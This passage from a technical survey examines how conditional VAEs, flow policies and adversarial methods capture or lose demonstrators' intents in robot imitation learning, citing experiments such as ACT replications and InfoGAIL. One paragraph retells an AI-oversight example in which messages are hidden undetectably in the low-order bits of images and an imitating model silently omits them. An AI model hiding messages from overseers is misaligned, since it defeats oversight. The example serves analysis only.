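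A learned prior can also adapt the proposals to the situation, but so can the decoder. In *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2019), a robot sets its own practice goals by sampling a CVAE. These are the robot's goals and not a demonstrator's, but the sampling works the same way. The prior is the same standard normal distribution in every scene, and the decoder receives an image of the current scene, so a code that produces a goal with a red puck in one scene can produce one with a blue puck in another. In simulation, this robot learned to push pucks almost as well as one given their true positions, while a version that ignored the scene when setting goals never improved on random behaviour.

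A fixed prior can thus be enough if the decoder's mapping from *z* to behavior depends on the situation. The same *z* may then mean different things in different situations, which matters when interpreting *z* as an intent.

### Where the uncertainty is

The prior's spread represents uncertainty about the intent before the person acts. The encoder's spread represents the uncertainty that remains once the recording is seen, such as the 20% chance that a driver who passed on the left was heading for B. The decoder's noise represents execution noise.

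None of these represents uncertainty caused by a lack of data, so the networks output ordinary-looking probabilities even for an intent with only a few recorded examples. Kingma and Welling describe an extension that would address this by also keeping a distribution over the decoder's weights, but they didn't test it.

The encoder's spread also depends on β. Suppose *z* is a single number, and increasing it by 1 changes the steering angle by three times the normal steering noise. If this linear decoder is held fixed, the best σ is √(β/(β + 9)), which is 0.32 at β = 1 and 0.73 at β = 10. The demonstration is equally clear in both cases, so a wide spread doesn't necessarily mean the person's intent was ambiguous.

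Another problem is that an ordinary Gaussian encoder can only output a distribution with one peak. If a left pass fits both a driver heading for A and one heading for B, and the codes for A and B are far apart, the correct posterior has two peaks. The encoder's distribution must then either concentrate on one destination or spread over codes in between that may correspond to neither.

### Categories or continuous codes?

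Now let *z* stand for the side on which the driver passes. If *z* is a categorical variable with two equally likely values, the encoder can identify the side with a KL term of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The decoder learns one steering angle for each value, so every draw from the prior gives a valid pass.

Suppose *z* is a single continuous variable, and the encoder gives left passes a mean of −1 and right passes a mean of +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The decoder steers −20 degrees when *z* is below −0.5 and +20 when it is above 0.5, and the angle changes steadily in between. Codes between −0.375 and 0.375 lead into the obstacle. Fewer than 1% of the codes in training fall in that range, so they add little to the reconstruction error. But 29% of draws from a standard normal prior fall there, and the policy would crash on those runs. A steeper decoder would shrink the dangerous range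 but couldn't eliminate it, because a continuous function can't get from −20 to +20 without passing through zero.

Hsiao, Kuo and Sun (2019), in *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors*, compared the two kinds of code on a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of four targets. A trained program produced 600 unlabelled demonstrations per target. The encoder processed each whole demonstration and output probabilities for four categories. They dropped the prior's dependence on the situation, because conditioning it on the whole sequence of situations would require ones the robot hasn't reached yet.

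Drawing a category involves picking the largest of several noisy scores, which again has no useful gradient. They used Gumbel-Softmax, a relative of the reparameterisation trick. The decoder receives the chosen category, while the gradient calculation uses a smooth approximation of the choice.

| Method | Success over 400 tests |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning without labels | 33.25% |
| Gaussian code drawn from the prior | 49.5% |
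| Gaussian code taken from a successful demonstration | 77.25% |
| Categorical code | 98% |
| Behavioural cloning with the true labels | 100% |

Hsiao and colleagues suggest that, in that test, a random Gaussian code often sent the gripper to a spot on the table that didn't match the target. The encoder helped, but it had to process demonstrations and layouts it hadn't been trained on. Categories have a large advantage here, but the experiment suits them because it has exactly four targets and four categories.

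When the model had fewer categories than there were behaviours, it grouped similar behaviours together. With more categories than behaviours, it found all the behaviours but split some of them across categories. In a driving simulator with two behaviours, keeping left and keeping right, the model still separated them when it had three or four categories, even though it received only image features.

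Categories are less suitable for quantities that vary by degrees, such as how much room the driver leaves. In *Goal-Conditioned Variational Autoencoder Trajectory Primitives with Continuous and Discrete Latent Codes*, Osa and Ikemoto (2019) combined a four-category code for the type of movement with a continuous code of five numbers for variations within a type. The decoder also receives the goal position, so neither code has to represent it. They trained the model on 4,000 synthetic movements made by perturbing four originals, such as reaching for a bottle from different angles. The test was easy for the categorical code because it had as many categories as there were original movements.

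### From whole demonstrations to short chunks

The earlier three-button policy could change sides at every step. Using one code *z* for a whole demonstration fixes this, because the program draws *z* once and keeps it, along with the choice of side.

Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017) built an early system of this kind in *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*. Its encoder was a recurrent network that processed the sequence of situations in both directions, averaged its outputs over time and produced one Gaussian code. One decoder predicted the action at each step, and another predicted the next situation. They trained the system on 1,500 reaching movements of a simulated robot arm, produced by 50 programs that each had their own target. The policy could also reproduce movements by ten other programs, using the codes the encoder produced from those movements.

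They also blended the codes of two demonstrations, and the arm reached for points between the two original targets, which they took as evidence that the codes were meaningful. A point halfway between two targets is a reasonable place to reach. In the yard, however, blending a left pass with a right pass would cause a collision, so smooth codes are useful only where the behaviours in between are valid.

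On a simulated walker, demonstrations with similar speeds had similar codes, but nearby codes often shared a style of movement even when the speeds differed. A single code therefore mixed what the walker was trying to achieve with how it moved. The cloned walking policy was fragile once it strayed from the demonstrations, so Wang and colleagues added further training in the simulator.

*Learning Latent Plans from Play* (2019) separates the goal from the plan for reaching it. Its data are "play", long recordings of a person operating a robot without a set task. The program cuts out a short sequence and treats its last situation as the goal. The encoder takes the whole sequence, while the prior takes only the current situation and the goal. The KL term pulls their distributions together, so the prior learns which plans people use to get from the current situation to the goal.

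As *PLATO* (2022) summarises the idea, a policy given only the goal misses the different ways of achieving it, and the latent plan is meant to capture them. In the yard, this would be like telling the model that the destination is A and using *z* to represent the side. However, the sequences last only one or two seconds, so a plan may cover reaching for a drawer handle but not the reason for opening the drawer. *PLATO* instead selects sequences around interactions with objects, and these can be longer and vary in length.

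### ACT and its missing style variable

Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a widely used method for training robot arms, also encodes short sequences. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for delicate two-handed tasks such as putting a battery into a remote control. The policy predicts a chunk of actions at a time, typically 100, or two seconds of movement. During training, the encoder takes the demonstrated chunk and the joint positions, without the camera images, and outputs a Gaussian code of 32 numbers, which Zhao and colleagues call a "style variable".

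They included *z* because people vary even when they repeat a task. When an operator passes tape from one robot hand to the other in mid-air, the handover happens in a slightly different place each time. If *z* can account for that variation, the decoder can focus on what has to be exact, such as keeping the grippers from colliding.

When the robot acts, ACT discards the encoder and sets *z* to zero, the mean of its prior, so it never samples an intent. Sohn and colleagues had also used the prior's mean when they wanted a single prediction. In the continuous version of the obstacle example, *z* = 0 leads straight into the obstacle.

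ACT reduces that danger somewhat by using absolute rather than squared reconstruction error, since the best single prediction under absolute error is the median. If 60% of drivers pass on the left, the median is −20 degrees, which is a valid pass. With an exactly even split, every angle from −20 to +20 has the same average error, so the loss neither favours the collision nor rules it out.

Zhao and colleagues tested the CVAE by removing it and training the same policy to predict actions from the situation alone. They used two simulated tasks, handing over a cube and inserting a peg into a socket. Each task had 50 demonstrations from a scripted program and 50 from a person. Removing the CVAE made almost no difference with the scripted demonstrations, but with the human demonstrations, average success fell from 35.3% to 2%. They concluded that the CVAE was crucial for learning from people.

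Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, repeated the test with the original code and demonstrations but could not reproduce that drop to 2% in any setting. Across ten pairs of training runs on the original images, success was 3.3 percentage points higher with the encoder than without it (95% confidence interval −7.0 to +13.6). In an earlier comparison on compressed copies of the images, success was higher without the encoder, at 45.2% versus 26.0%. The 2023 paper doesn't report how long the policies in its test trained or how many runs it used, and Kang couldn't establish what caused the original result.

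Kang also replaced the encoder's *z* with zero, which changed the reconstruction error by less than 1%, so *z* carried almost no useful information about the demonstrated actions. When Kang instead replaced the encoder's output with random noise throughout training, success on the cube task was 74.0%, compared with 74.4% with a working encoder and 74.2% with none. The encoder could still provide a modest benefit, but ACT's success is poor evidence that a CVAE has captured a demonstrator's style.

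Removing the KL penalty made *z* informative, and at one point in training it cut the reconstruction error by 84%. Kang then tested whether *z* could predict the timing, speed, smoothness or path length of the whole demonstration, and it did essentially no better than guessing the average. It predicted speed within the two-second chunk fairly well. *z* described the movement within the chunk, which is enough for reconstruction, but not the persistent habit that "style" suggests.

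### Procedures that are hard to run backwards

The restriction to "reversible" algorithms that Taylor and colleagues raised in 2016 arises because the encoder has to infer the hidden choice from the action. If that takes far more computation than the encoder can do, the decoder never receives the codes it needs to learn from.

*Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) studies how to learn to infer causes from their effects. In one example, a surface's brightness depends on the light falling on it and on how much it reflects. A grey patch in an image could be white paper in dim light or dark paper in bright light. The method learns the probability of each cause given its effects, then samples the causes one step at a time. With enough examples, the learned probabilities converge to the correct ones.

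The method had trouble when causes almost completely determined their effects, because the usual way of sampling explanations then produced poor training examples. Stuhlmüller and colleagues addressed this by first learning a version of the problem with all probabilities kept between 0.2 and 0.8, then adjusting those limits in stages toward the original problem.

Some procedures probably have no such gradual route. Taylor and colleagues describe one while discussing how to oversee AI systems. In a version adapted to imitation, a person makes pictures of cats and hides an encrypted message in the lowest-order bits of each image, where changes are too small to notice. The person encrypts the message with a public key. Choosing, encrypting and hiding the message is quick, but recovering it from the picture without the matching private key is meant to be infeasible.

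Suppose we train a CVAE on these pictures, with *z* standing for the message. The encoder can't recover the message, and a wrong guess doesn't help the decoder reproduce the hidden bits. The loss is therefore lower if the decoder ignores *z* and treats those bits as random noise. The trained model then produces convincing pictures of cats with no messages in them. Someone without the private key couldn't tell that the messages, which were the whole purpose of the pictures, are missing.

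The intent behind most physical demonstrations is far easier to infer. A driver's choice of side, for example, is visible in the steering. The limit also applies only to hidden choices and hidden intermediate steps. A decoder can do a difficult calculation forwards if the situation contains everything it needs. The limit matters more for someone like the topologist in Taylor and colleagues' example, whose published answer may reveal little about the search that led to it. Recording the hidden steps with the answer would help, just as recording each message with its picture would, but the training data would then have to include what the encoder was supposed to infer.

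## When does a generative model lose some of the demonstrated intents?

In this section, an intent is a mode, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right. A model can lose an intent even when the recorded actions make it obvious. Sometimes leaving the intent out lowers the training loss. In other cases, the model learns every intent but also produces many actions that belong to none of them.

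### Posterior collapse with two possible actions

In posterior collapse, the code *z* of a CVAE carries no information about the demonstrated action. The encoder outputs the prior for every demonstration, and the decoder predicts the average action regardless of *z*.

Suppose in one situation people take the actions +d and −d equally often. The code *z* has two values, equally likely under the prior. The decoder outputs a bell curve with variance 1 centered on its prediction, so the reconstruction error is half the squared distance between the action and the prediction. If *z* carries no information, the best prediction is 0 and the error is d²/2.

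Now let the encoder pick the value of *z* that matches the action with probability (1 + c)/2, where c runs from 0 (no information) to 1 (certainty). The decoder's best predictions are then +cd and −cd, and the loss is

loss(c) = ½d²(1 − c²) + β KL(c).

KL(c) is at least c²/2, and is close to c²/2 when c is small. An informative code therefore reduces the loss by ½d²c², but its KL term adds at least ½βc². The total loss can fall only if β < d². If β ≥ d², even perfect training ends in collapse.

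For d = 2, the threshold is β = 4. A fully certain code lowers the loss by 2 but adds a penalty of β ln 2, so it beats having no code only when β is below about 2.9. When β is between 2.9 and 4, the best code is only partly informative.

| β | Decoder's two actions | Chance that *z* matches the side | Information in *z* (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.00 | over 99.9% | 0.69 |
| 2 | ±1.92 | 98% | 0.59 |
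| 3 | ±1.55 | 89% | 0.34 |
| 3.5 | ±1.16 | 79% | 0.18 |
| 3.9 | ±0.54 | 64% | 0.04 |
| 4 or more | 0 | 50% | 0 |

A policy can fail well before full collapse, because its actions shrink towards the average. In the yard, the obstacle blocks angles up to 15 degrees, three quarters of the drivers' usual 20. If the same proportion applies here, this policy would hit the obstacle once its actions shrink to ±1.5, which happens at a β of about 3.1. At that point *z* still carries nearly half the information needed to identify the side.

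The threshold also depends on the units, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reconstruction error. If one unit is 2 degrees of steering noise, the drivers in the yard have d = 10 and the threshold is 100. If a programmer rescales the angles so that 40 degrees counts as 1 and keeps the same loss, d falls to 0.5 and the threshold falls to 0.25.

Rare intents disappear at a lower β. If only 1 driver in 100 passes on the right, and the prior matches that split, a fully certain code lowers the loss by 0.079 but adds a penalty of 0.056β. It is therefore better than no code only when β is below about 1.4, compared with 2.9 for an even split.

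*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar rule for Gaussian codes, in which a VAE collapses when the variance its decoder assumes exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction. Multiplying the KL term by β has the same effect on the best code as setting the decoder's variance to β. The two actions above have variance d², so the two rules agree. In a test on synthetic data with a largest variance of 1, the KL term fell to zero when the decoder's variance reached 1, as predicted. Collapse can therefore come from the training objective itself, in which case better optimisation would not prevent it.

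### The information needed to keep several modes

Datres and colleagues extend the argument to any number of modes. They start from a known identity that splits the average KL term in two:

average KL = I(a; z | s) + KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z | s)).

The mutual information I(a; z | s) measures, in nats, how much *z* adds to what the situation already tells us about the action. q(z | s) is the mixture of the encoder's outputs over all demonstrations in that situation. The second term therefore measures how much the codes the decoder receives in training differ from those it will receive from the prior when the robot acts.

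The decoder can reliably reproduce the demonstrated mode only if *z* carries enough information to identify it. For K equally likely modes and no errors, this takes at least log K nats, which is 0.69 for 2 modes, 1.39 for 4 and 2.77 for 16. If the decoder may produce the wrong mode 10% of the time, the minimum falls to 0.37 nats for 2 modes and 0.95 for 4.

Their other result is that the KL penalty limits how much information *z* can carry. Let C be the loss of a model that ignores *z*. Its KL term is zero, so C doesn't depend on β. The best possible model's loss is at most C and includes β times its own KL term. If the reconstruction error can't be negative, that KL term is at most C/β, and so is the information in *z*. Keeping K equally likely modes without error takes log K of information, so β can be at most C / log K.

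A β below that limit doesn't guarantee success. In the two-action example, C is 2, so at β = 4 the formula allows up to 0.5 nats, but the best code carries no information.

### Results on the navigation tasks

Datres and colleagues tested these results on the four simulated navigation tasks in which regression never succeeded. One task has two routes around obstacles. Another has two left-or-right choices in a row, for a total of four routes. The other two tasks have 16 routes each. In one, the routes lead to 16 different goals, and in the other, they pass through 16 corridors to the same endpoint. A path succeeds if it hits nothing, ends near a valid endpoint and is not much shorter than the demonstrations.

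They trained CVAEs with a range of β values on the two easier tasks:

| β | Success with two routes | Success with four routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 77% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

By the C/β formula, the decoder can recover the right route 90% of the time only if β is at most 1.25 for two routes and 0.365 for four. But the policies failed at much lower values. With two routes, success was down to 17% at β = 0.31. With four, it was 73% at β = 0.02 and zero at β = 0.04.

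The weakest penalty also did worse than the next one up, most clearly with two routes. The average KL in that case was 2.63 nats, almost four times what is needed to tell two routes apart. The weakest penalty probably did worse because the encoder's codes had drifted away from the prior, so the decoder received unfamiliar codes when the policy acted.

One suggested way to choose β starts with training a model at a β low enough to keep the modes. That model's reconstruction error and KL term give the β at which its solution would do no better than a collapsed model, and the recommended β is half that value. This gave 0.125 for two routes and 0.014 for four, and all the tested values below those recommendations met the 90% target. The method requires knowing or estimating the number of modes.

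On the 16-route tasks, the generative policies covered at least 94% of the routes but often failed. Datres and colleagues report success rates of 37% to 52%, although one entry in their full results is 34%. A policy can cover all 16 routes and still crash half the time, because a route counts as covered if at least one successful run takes it.

Another approach is to penalise only the mismatch term and leave the information term free, which avoids the C/β limit. One such model kept more information about the routes, and codes from its encoder led to valid paths 72% of the time on average across the four tasks, compared with 65% for the ordinary CVAE. But a robot has to use codes from the prior, and those led to valid paths 57% of the time, compared with 61% for the ordinary CVAE.

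### ACT's default setting

ACT uses β = 10 by default. Datres and colleagues warn that this value is likely to produce policies with only one mode. They didn't train ACT itself, but Kang's measurements of ACT support the warning. Kang's trained models had a reconstruction error of about 0.09, and each nat of information adds 10 to the loss, so by the C/β formula *z* can carry at most about 0.009 nats. Telling two equally likely modes apart without error takes 0.69 nats.

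Lowering β didn't quickly solve the problem. At β = 0.001 the formula allows up to 90 nats, but Kang found only about 0.002. The demonstrations might have contained nothing for *z* to capture, so Kang also made a dataset with a hidden choice. A program flipped a coin to decide whether one robot hand would pass a cube to the other at a high or low position. The encoder could infer the choice from the demonstrated actions, but at first the decoder's images did not show it.

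At β = 0.001 and above, *z* still hardly helped the decoder. At β = 0.00001, it cut the early reconstruction error by 76% to 83%, but the policies succeeded less often than policies with no encoder. ACT sets *z* to zero when it acts, so the decoder no longer receives the information it relied on in training. Kang leaves open how much of the collapse comes from the penalty rather than other causes, such as the encoder and decoder learning at different speeds.

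The latent *z* helps on some tasks. On Push-T, the block-pushing benchmark, it reduced Kang's reconstruction error by 14% at β = 0.01. Like ACT, *ACiT* (2026), a more recent robot policy, trains a CVAE code and sets it to zero when the robot acts.

### Diffusion and flow policies

Diffusion and flow policies have no intent code. They start with one random number for each dimension of the action and gradually turn these numbers into an action.

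A flow policy learns from blends of noise and demonstrated actions. For each training example, the program draws noise *u* and a time *t* between 0 and 1, and computes

aₜ = (1 − t)u + t a.

The network receives the blend aₜ, the time and the situation, and learns to predict a − u, the direction from the noise to the action, by minimizing the squared error. When the robot acts, the program starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps. Datres and colleagues used 10 steps in their experiments.

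Squared error made the regression policy steer into the obstacle, but it does less harm here because the network makes a new prediction at every step. When the two actions are +2 and −2, the input at t = 0 is pure noise and fits both equally well, so the network moves it towards their average. Halfway through, an input of +1 is far more likely to be a blend containing +2 than one containing −2, so the network moves it towards +2. The initial noise therefore determines which action the policy takes.

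A diffusion policy works similarly. The program adds different amounts of noise to demonstrated actions and trains a network to recover the originals. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many steps, 100 in these experiments.

Neither kind of policy has an encoder or a KL penalty, so posterior collapse can't occur. But they also lack an encoder to estimate the intent behind a recorded demonstration, and they take longer to generate an action. In simulation, the flow policy produced about 6 action chunks per second, compared with about 30 for a CVAE and 34 for regression.

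These policies can still lose modes if the map from noise to action is too smooth. Suppose the output never changes by more than L times the change in the noise. The obstacle blocks 30 degrees, from −15 to +15, so an interval of noise at least 30/L units wide must lead into it. If that interval is at the centre of a standard normal distribution, at least 12% of draws lead to a crash when L is 100 degrees per unit, and at least 55% do when L is 20. The continuous CVAE code in the yard led to crashes for the same reason.

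More modes require more gaps between them, and all the gaps have to fit into the same noise distribution. Datres and colleagues prove that L/Δ, where Δ is the smallest distance between two modes, limits the number of modes a policy can produce with more than a given probability. Adding noise dimensions doesn't change this limit. They also derive a minimum probability for invalid actions. By their formula, L/Δ must be at least 20 for a policy to give each of 16 modes more than a 1% chance while producing invalid actions only 1% of the time.

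On the 16-route tasks, the estimated L/Δ for the flow policy was only 1.7 and 2.6. When two noise vectors led to different routes, about half of the points tried on the straight line between them led to invalid paths. With two or four routes, L/Δ was much higher, at about 8 and 18, and almost none of the points in between led to invalid paths. The policies' success followed the same pattern, which suggests that smoothness explains many of the crashes. Methods that stabilise training by making a network smoother could therefore make a policy lose modes.

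### How often robot demonstrations fork

This matters only if the demonstrations contain several modes. To count them, Datres and colleagues took a recorded situation and found similar situations in other demonstrations. They fitted a mixture of bell curves to those situations and the actions that followed, then counted the separate peaks with at least 2.5% of the probability. On the navigation tasks, where the true counts are 2, 4, 16 and 16, this method gave 2.0, 4.0, 15.97 and 15.92.

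The same method produced the averages close to one on common robot benchmarks. Over the next 10 actions, the average number of modes was 1.01 for LIBERO (a collection of tasks specified in words), 1.04 for Meta-World (50 tasks for a simulated arm), and 1.07 for Push-T. A block-pushing task and a simulated kitchen each averaged about 1.14. Researchers have used several of these benchmarks to show that their policies can handle multiple modes.

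An average over all situations can hide an important choice, because a demonstration may contain only one. The same research group built a real surgical task in which every demonstrator had to choose a side, but the task's average over 10 actions was only 1.47. Over 30 actions it was 2.27, somewhat above the true number of 2.

In that task, a robot had to grasp bowel tissue in a model abdomen without touching a marked area in the middle. There were 90 demonstrations, half on each side of the mark. Each policy then had 20 attempts:

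| Policy | Successes | Sides used |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 of 20 | neither |
| CVAE with a learned prior | 17 of 20 | both |
| Flow | 19 of 20 | both |
| Latent-variable model that collapsed to one side | 17 of 20 | one |

The regression policy grasped the marked area every time. The collapsed model lost one of the two demonstrated sides but succeeded as often as the CVAE that kept both. The success rate therefore would not show that a model had lost the side a surgeon preferred.

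### What a benchmark win is evidence of

Generative policies can beat regression even when there is almost no ambiguity. On Meta-World, which averages 1.04 modes, Datres and colleagues recorded success rates of 74% for a CVAE with a learned prior, 58% for regression and 34% for a flow policy. The flow policy can also represent several modes, so this ability can't explain the ranking.

Pan and colleagues tested other explanations for why flow policies do well on some tasks. Flow policies learn a distribution of actions, receive random noise during training, and refine an action over several steps, with a training target for each step. To test these features separately, they built simpler policies that never learn a distribution. Regression with only noise added did no better than ordinary regression, and regression with only refinement added did worse. The minimal iterative policy, which has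 both, roughly matched flow.

This policy predicts each action twice. In training, the network first predicts the demonstrated action from the situation alone, then receives a blend of 90% demonstrated action and 10% noise and predicts the action again. When the robot acts, the first prediction replaces the demonstrated action, with no noise added. The policy therefore always produces the same action in the same situation, so it can't represent two intents there. On the hardest group of LIBERO tasks, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression.

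In another test, Pan and colleagues removed the ambiguity from the training data. They recorded new demonstrations from a flow policy that always started from zero noise, so it never made a random choice. Flow's success rate was 20 percentage points higher than regression's when both were trained on the original human data, and 8 points higher when both were trained on the new data. This suggests that hidden ambiguity may explain part of flow's advantage, but not all of it.

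The researchers found that when small errors moved the robot into an unfamiliar situation, flow and the minimal iterative policy stayed closer to the kinds of actions experts take. They think this explains the better results on precise tasks, but they don't know why refinement has this effect. Their experiments also don't establish how much ambiguity matters when one policy learns many tasks.

Varied behaviour isn't good evidence that a policy has captured intent. Pan and colleagues found that when people did chores in different orders in a simulated kitchen, regression policies reproduced about as much of that variety as flow policies. They attribute this to the recordings rarely containing two nearly identical situations with conflicting actions. A regression policy can then fit both orders by switching between them on small differences in what it observes. For example, it may start with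 the kettle because the arm began a centimetre further left, even though the person may have started there because they wanted tea.

A policy's success rate is evidence about intent only if different intents call for different actions in the same situation and the score depends on taking the intended one. *Current as Touch* (2026) compares a task of this kind with one where following the user matters much less. It tested an ACT-style encoder on a robot hand, with 10 trials for each setting. As the KL weight rose from 0 to 0.0001, success fell from 100% to 30% when the hand had to close into a fist as the user did, but stayed at 90% or 100% when it had to grasp a bottle.

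## What other methods discover intents in unlabelled demonstrations?

The KL term in a CVAE penalises information in the code *z*, and a strong enough penalty makes the model fail to distinguish intents. Several other methods sort unlabelled demonstrations by intent without that penalty. Some reward the learner for using *z*, while others alternate between estimating the intent behind each demonstration and refitting the policy. In this section, intent means whatever separates one group of demonstrations from another, such as the target a robot arm reaches for or the side on which a car overtakes.

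### Adversarial imitation

Adversarial imitation trains two networks against each other, much like the judge that Taylor and colleagues considered for question answering. Ho and Ermon introduced the standard version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment, usually a simulator, and the program records the situations and actions.
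2. A second network, the discriminator, receives single pairs of a situation and an action, some from the policy and some from the demonstrations. It learns to output D(s, a), the probability that a pair came from the policy.
3. The policy learns by trial and error to produce pairs with a low D, which the discriminator classifies as demonstrated.

GAIL trains the policy in situations that the policy's own actions lead to, so it can learn to recover from small errors, whereas behavioural cloning trains only on situations the demonstrators reached. But GAIL needs an environment to run the policy in during training.

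GAIL can still lose intents. Suppose half the drivers in the yard pass on the left, and the policy always does. With equal numbers of state-action pairs from the drivers and the policy, a perfect discriminator outputs 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, for a left pass and 0 for a right pass. The lower output means that passing on the right would earn a better score, but the policy learns only from actions it takes, and it never passes on the right.

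A policy that receives a code *z* may use both sides without *z* representing intent. If the policy ignores *z* and picks a side at random, the discriminator can't distinguish its passes from the drivers'.

### A reward for making the code recoverable

Two early papers, *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) and *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues, 2017), reward the policy for behaviour from which the latent intent *z* can be recovered. Both methods draw *z* from a fixed prior and give it to the policy. A third network, Q(z | s, a), predicts *z* from the policy's states and actions. The policy's reward is the discriminator's reward plus w log Q(z | s, a), where w is a weight.

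The term comes from the mutual information between *z* and the policy's behaviour τ:

I(z; τ) = H(z) − H(z | τ).

H(z) is the entropy of *z*, the uncertainty about it before seeing any behaviour (0.69 nats for two equally likely codes). H(z | τ) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, which equals −E[log p(z | τ)]. Calculating it requires the exact posterior p(z | τ), which is unavailable, so both papers use Q instead. The two are related by

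E[log p(z | τ)] = E[log Q(z | τ)] + E[KL(p(z | τ) ‖ Q(z | τ))].

As with the ELBO, dropping the KL term gives a lower bound:

I(z; τ) ≥ H(z) + E[log Q(z | τ)].

Suppose one code leads to a left pass 90% of the time and the other to a right pass 90% of the time. The best Q gives the more likely code a probability of 0.9, and the bound equals the true information, 0.37 nats. A poorly trained Q that gives it only 0.7 lowers the bound to 0.25. If the policy ignores *z*, the information is zero and the best Q gives each code a probability of 0.5. Training Q therefore brings the bound closer to the true information, and training the policy increases that information.

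In practice, both papers apply Q to single situation-action pairs. Li and colleagues thought processing whole trajectories would take too much computation, especially with camera images.

A CVAE's encoder trains on the demonstrations, whereas Q trains on the policy's own behaviour, where *z* is known because the program sampled it. Q's guess about a person's intent is therefore reliable only to the extent that the policy behaves like that person.

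InfoGAIL also assumes that the prior probability of each intent is known before training. Suppose the program draws two codes equally often, but only 10% of drivers pass on the right. To match the drivers exactly while making the code *z* as recoverable as possible, the policy has to pass on the left every time under one code and 80% of the time under the other. After a left pass, the probability that the policy was following the first code is only 56%. The policy could make the codes easier to tell apart only by passing on the right more often than the drivers do.

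### Reaching for two or four targets

Hausman and colleagues tested the added term on a simulated arm with two joints. In the demonstrations, the arm reached for several targets. They shuffled the recorded pairs to hide which ones belonged together from the learner. The code was either a category, with as many values as there were targets, or a continuous number.

| Targets and code | Targets reached with the added term | Targets reached without it |
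|---|---|---|
| 2 targets, categorical | 2 | 1 |
| 2 targets, continuous | 2 | 1 |
| 4 targets, categorical | 4 | 2 |
| 4 targets, continuous | 2 | 2 |

With the added term, the learner recovered every target when the code had the right number of categories, but not reliably when it had to infer that number.

The results were similar for a simulated two-legged walker whose demonstrations mixed running forwards, running backwards and jumping. Without the term, the walker jumped regardless of the code, but with it, each code produced one of the three skills, nearly as well as the programs that supplied the demonstrations. On a more complex humanoid, running backwards was still noticeably worse than in the demonstrations.

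In another test, all the demonstrations reached a single target in one consistent way, but the policy still had two codes, and the arm learned a different route for each. Hausman and colleagues present this as discovering several ways to do a task, which can be useful. But it is a reason for caution when using the method to infer intent, because the term rewards any difference that Q can detect, whether or not the demonstrators differed in that way.

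### Overtaking on the left or right

Li and colleagues used human demonstrations from a racing simulator. Drivers took a bend in the inside or outside lane in one task and overtook a car on the left or right in the other. The researchers used 80 demonstrations of 100 frames each and a code with two equally likely values. The policy received the camera image, the car's speed, its damage and its last two actions. They initialised the policy with behavioural cloning and gave it an extra reward for each moment it stayed on the road.

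By the end of training, each code almost always produced one of the two manoeuvres. When overtaking, ordinary GAIL passed on the right, then swung suddenly to the left once it was ahead of the other car. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which checks only single pairs. The swing produced pairs that resembled those of drivers who passed on the left, although no driver had made the whole movement.

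They then applied Q to the human drivers' recordings and checked whether it identified the side. It was right for 81.9% of the overtaking pairs and for nearly all the pairs in the bend. On overtaking, chance is 50%, a standard clustering method (k-means) scored 55.4%, and a neural network classifier trained on labels scored 90.8%. InfoGAIL came fairly close to that classifier without using labels. However, Li and colleagues don't say whether they kept the scored pairs out of training.

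They also report that their policy drove slightly further than the human driver before crashing. Those runs used no intent code and included an extra reward for speed, so they provide no evidence about inferring intent.

### Behaviours between the demonstrated ones

In the bend, Li and colleagues also gave the policy an even blend of the two codes, and the car drove a path between the two lanes. Blending codes is useful when an intent varies by degrees, such as a preferred speed. A robot that has seen demonstrations at 1 and 3 metres per second might then move at 2 metres per second for someone who prefers that speed.

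Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations* that InfoGAIL discovers intents unreliably. In a simple maze, demonstrators travelled from a start to a goal through different points along a line in the middle. Giving InfoGAIL's information term more weight didn't produce more useful routes, as some clumped together and others strayed arbitrarily. Forcing the code to change smoothly across the maze spread the routes out more evenly, but many no longer headed for the goal.

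Their method, Guided Strategy Discovery (GSD), learns a relevance score *f* between 0 and 1 for each pair of a situation and an action. When the learner moves from one pair to the next, the code that the recovery network assigns may change by at most

C × (distance between the pairs) × f(next pair),

where C is a constant. With C = 1 and a distance of 0.5, the code can change by 0.45 if the next pair has a relevance of 0.9, but only by 0.05 if it has a relevance of 0.1. The learner therefore gains little by being different in places that don't matter to the task.

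To learn *f*, the method splits the discriminator's score into *f*, which doesn't depend on *z*, and a part that does. Training penalises the part that depends on *z*, which pushes as much of the score as possible into *f*. *f* should then cover the whole region over which demonstrators vary, including the gaps between individual demonstrations.

The experiments tested GSD on a running robot's speed, a car's distance when overtaking and the place where an arm puts an object. Each range was divided into five equal intervals, and scripted programs provided five demonstrations for each training interval. In the interpolation test, the learner trained on the first, third and fifth intervals and had to produce behaviour in the other two. In the extrapolation test, it trained on the second and fourth and had to produce behaviour in the outermost two. Each test drew up to 50 codes, ran the policy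 with each and kept the result closest to the target. With 50 codes, GSD's average error was 18.3% lower than the next best method's for interpolation and 24.6% lower for extrapolation. GSD showed no clear improvement in interpolating the robot's speed.

This score measures whether at least one code produces the wanted behaviour, which is an easier test than inferring the right code for a particular person. Sreeramdass and colleagues also chose tasks with one continuous quantity and avoided tasks with separate modes. In the yard, the gap between modes contains the obstacle, so filling it would be a mistake.

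### Intents that change during the task

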